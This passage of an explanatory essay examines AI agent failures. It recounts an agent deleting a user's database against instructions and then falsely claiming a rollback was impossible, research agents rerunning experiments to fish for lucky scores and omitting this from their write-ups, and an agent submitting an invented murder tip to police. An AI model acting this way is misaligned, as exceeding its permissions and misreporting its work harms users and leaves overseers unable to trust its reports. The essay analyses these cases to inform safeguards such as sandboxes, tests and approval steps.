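The deletion itself was not flattery. Lemkin had told the agent to leave everything alone, so pleasing him would have meant doing nothing. The agent may have been wrongly sure that its command was safe, but the public record does not establish this.

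The agent's own explanation doesn't settle it either. In screenshots quoted by Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". A language model can write a fluent account of its motives whether or not the account describes what happened inside it. An abject confession is also what an angry user seems to want, and Sharma and colleagues had already seen chatbots admit to mistakes they hadn't made. Lemkin's complaint was justified, but that doesn't show that the agent panicked. The charge of a cover-up calls for the same caution, because chatbots often invent data and can do so without any motive to deceive.

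The false statement about the rollback is the part of the incident most like a chatbot's overconfidence. It could also have done more lasting harm than the deletion. The Stack thought Lemkin had believed it at first, and if he had kept believing it, a loss that one rollback repaired would have become permanent.

### Research reports that overstated their results

Agents that do research may report on work that nobody has watched. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The benchmark was a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

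In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) put Sol's improvement at 15% of the human researchers' after adjusting for speed. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was.

The models had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. Suppose, for example, that a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so anyone who reports only that run will seem to have found an improvement. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs in passing, and only for some of its measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that those methods did little or relied on existing work.

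The transcripts show that both models had recognised the extra runs would falsely inflate their scores, so this was not overconfidence in the sense of an honest overestimate. Fable 5 described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Owen and Bye think the behaviour was probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They leave open whether it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

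It wasn't flattery in the narrow sense either, because no user had expressed a belief for the models to endorse. But reward hacking and flattery can both come from training that rewards work for looking good to whoever scores it. A model trained this way may praise a poem when someone asks for an opinion on it, or write up a result as a discovery because a laboratory asked for one.

Most sentences in each write-up were accurate, but the write-up was misleading because of what it omitted. Epoch's researchers had to check the experiments to discover this, and Owen and Bye say that needing such checks undercuts the value of using AI for research. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher with a method based on the human paper but did not mention the paper, which it had apparently memorised.

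### The false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fabrication explains only part of the incident.

The agent's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agent wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no such description, and the agent had invented both the sighting and the witness.

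If someone had asked a chatbot for sample text to test a form, the same sentence would have been an acceptable answer. The agent may have written it as filler for an example. The harm came from submitting it to a real police force. An honest message saying "this is a test" would also have been an unwanted submission, though it wouldn't have misled anyone. The agent's instructions ruled out several kinds of action, such as making purchases or entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the behaviour as submitting a sensitive form when the agent should not have, not as fabrication.

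The most important fault was therefore failing to tell an exercise from the real world, and ordinary chat rarely exposes this fault. Fabrication made the result worse by turning a stray form into false evidence.

The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic says that this and the other incidents in its report had minimal effects in the real world. But the agent sent the tip on 18 July, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). For almost twelve weeks, the website's spam filter was the only working safeguard. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

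### Where agents are easier to check than advice

Still, an agent's mistakes can be easier to catch than a chatbot's. When a tenant gives up her deposit on a chatbot's bad advice, she leaves no record that anyone will examine. An agent usually leaves a log of every command, and much of its work can be tested automatically. If an agent writes a program to sort invoices by date and the program doesn't work, a test can show this within seconds, however confident the agent was. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that many evaluations have found agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Companies trust agents with code partly because the work is easy to check.

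Checks also make long tasks more likely to succeed. If nine out of ten errors are caught and corrected as they happen, an agent that is 98% reliable at each step becomes 99.8% reliable, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to about 90%.

An operator doesn't have to check every step equally. If only three of the 50 steps are irreversible, such as making a payment, the chance that the agent gets at least one of them wrong is about 6%. If a person catches nine in ten of those errors, the chance that one gets through falls to about 0.6%. The agent may still fail at most of its tasks, but somebody can repair nearly all of the failures. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because an error in a reversible step can lead the agent to pay the wrong supplier, and the payment itself may then look normal.

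Engineers can also let an agent practise in a sandbox, a closed environment such as a copy of a database, where it can delete everything without affecting the original. Lemkin's agent could reach the live data. If it had been working on a separate copy, the result would have been a failed test instead of a public scandal. Backups can restore data after it has been deleted, as the rollback did for Lemkin. A person who has followed a chatbot's advice to leave a job or stop taking a drug has no comparable safeguard.

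An overconfident agent's mistakes can get past each of these protections. Tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for, and in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, most of the solutions that looked right to a reviewing agent were wrong. A sandbox protects the outside world only while the agent stays inside it, and an agent that never leaves can't pay a bill or answer a customer. Research has few quick tests, so exposing the inflated write-ups took expert work.

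An approval step depends on the judgment of the person approving. If an agent's request to run a command includes a claim of 92% confidence that the command is safe, the approver is in much the same position as the people in the film quiz, who became more confident when they could consult an AI's wrong answers. An operator can strengthen the check by showing the approver the evidence, such as a list of the files the command would delete, and leaving out the agent's confidence.
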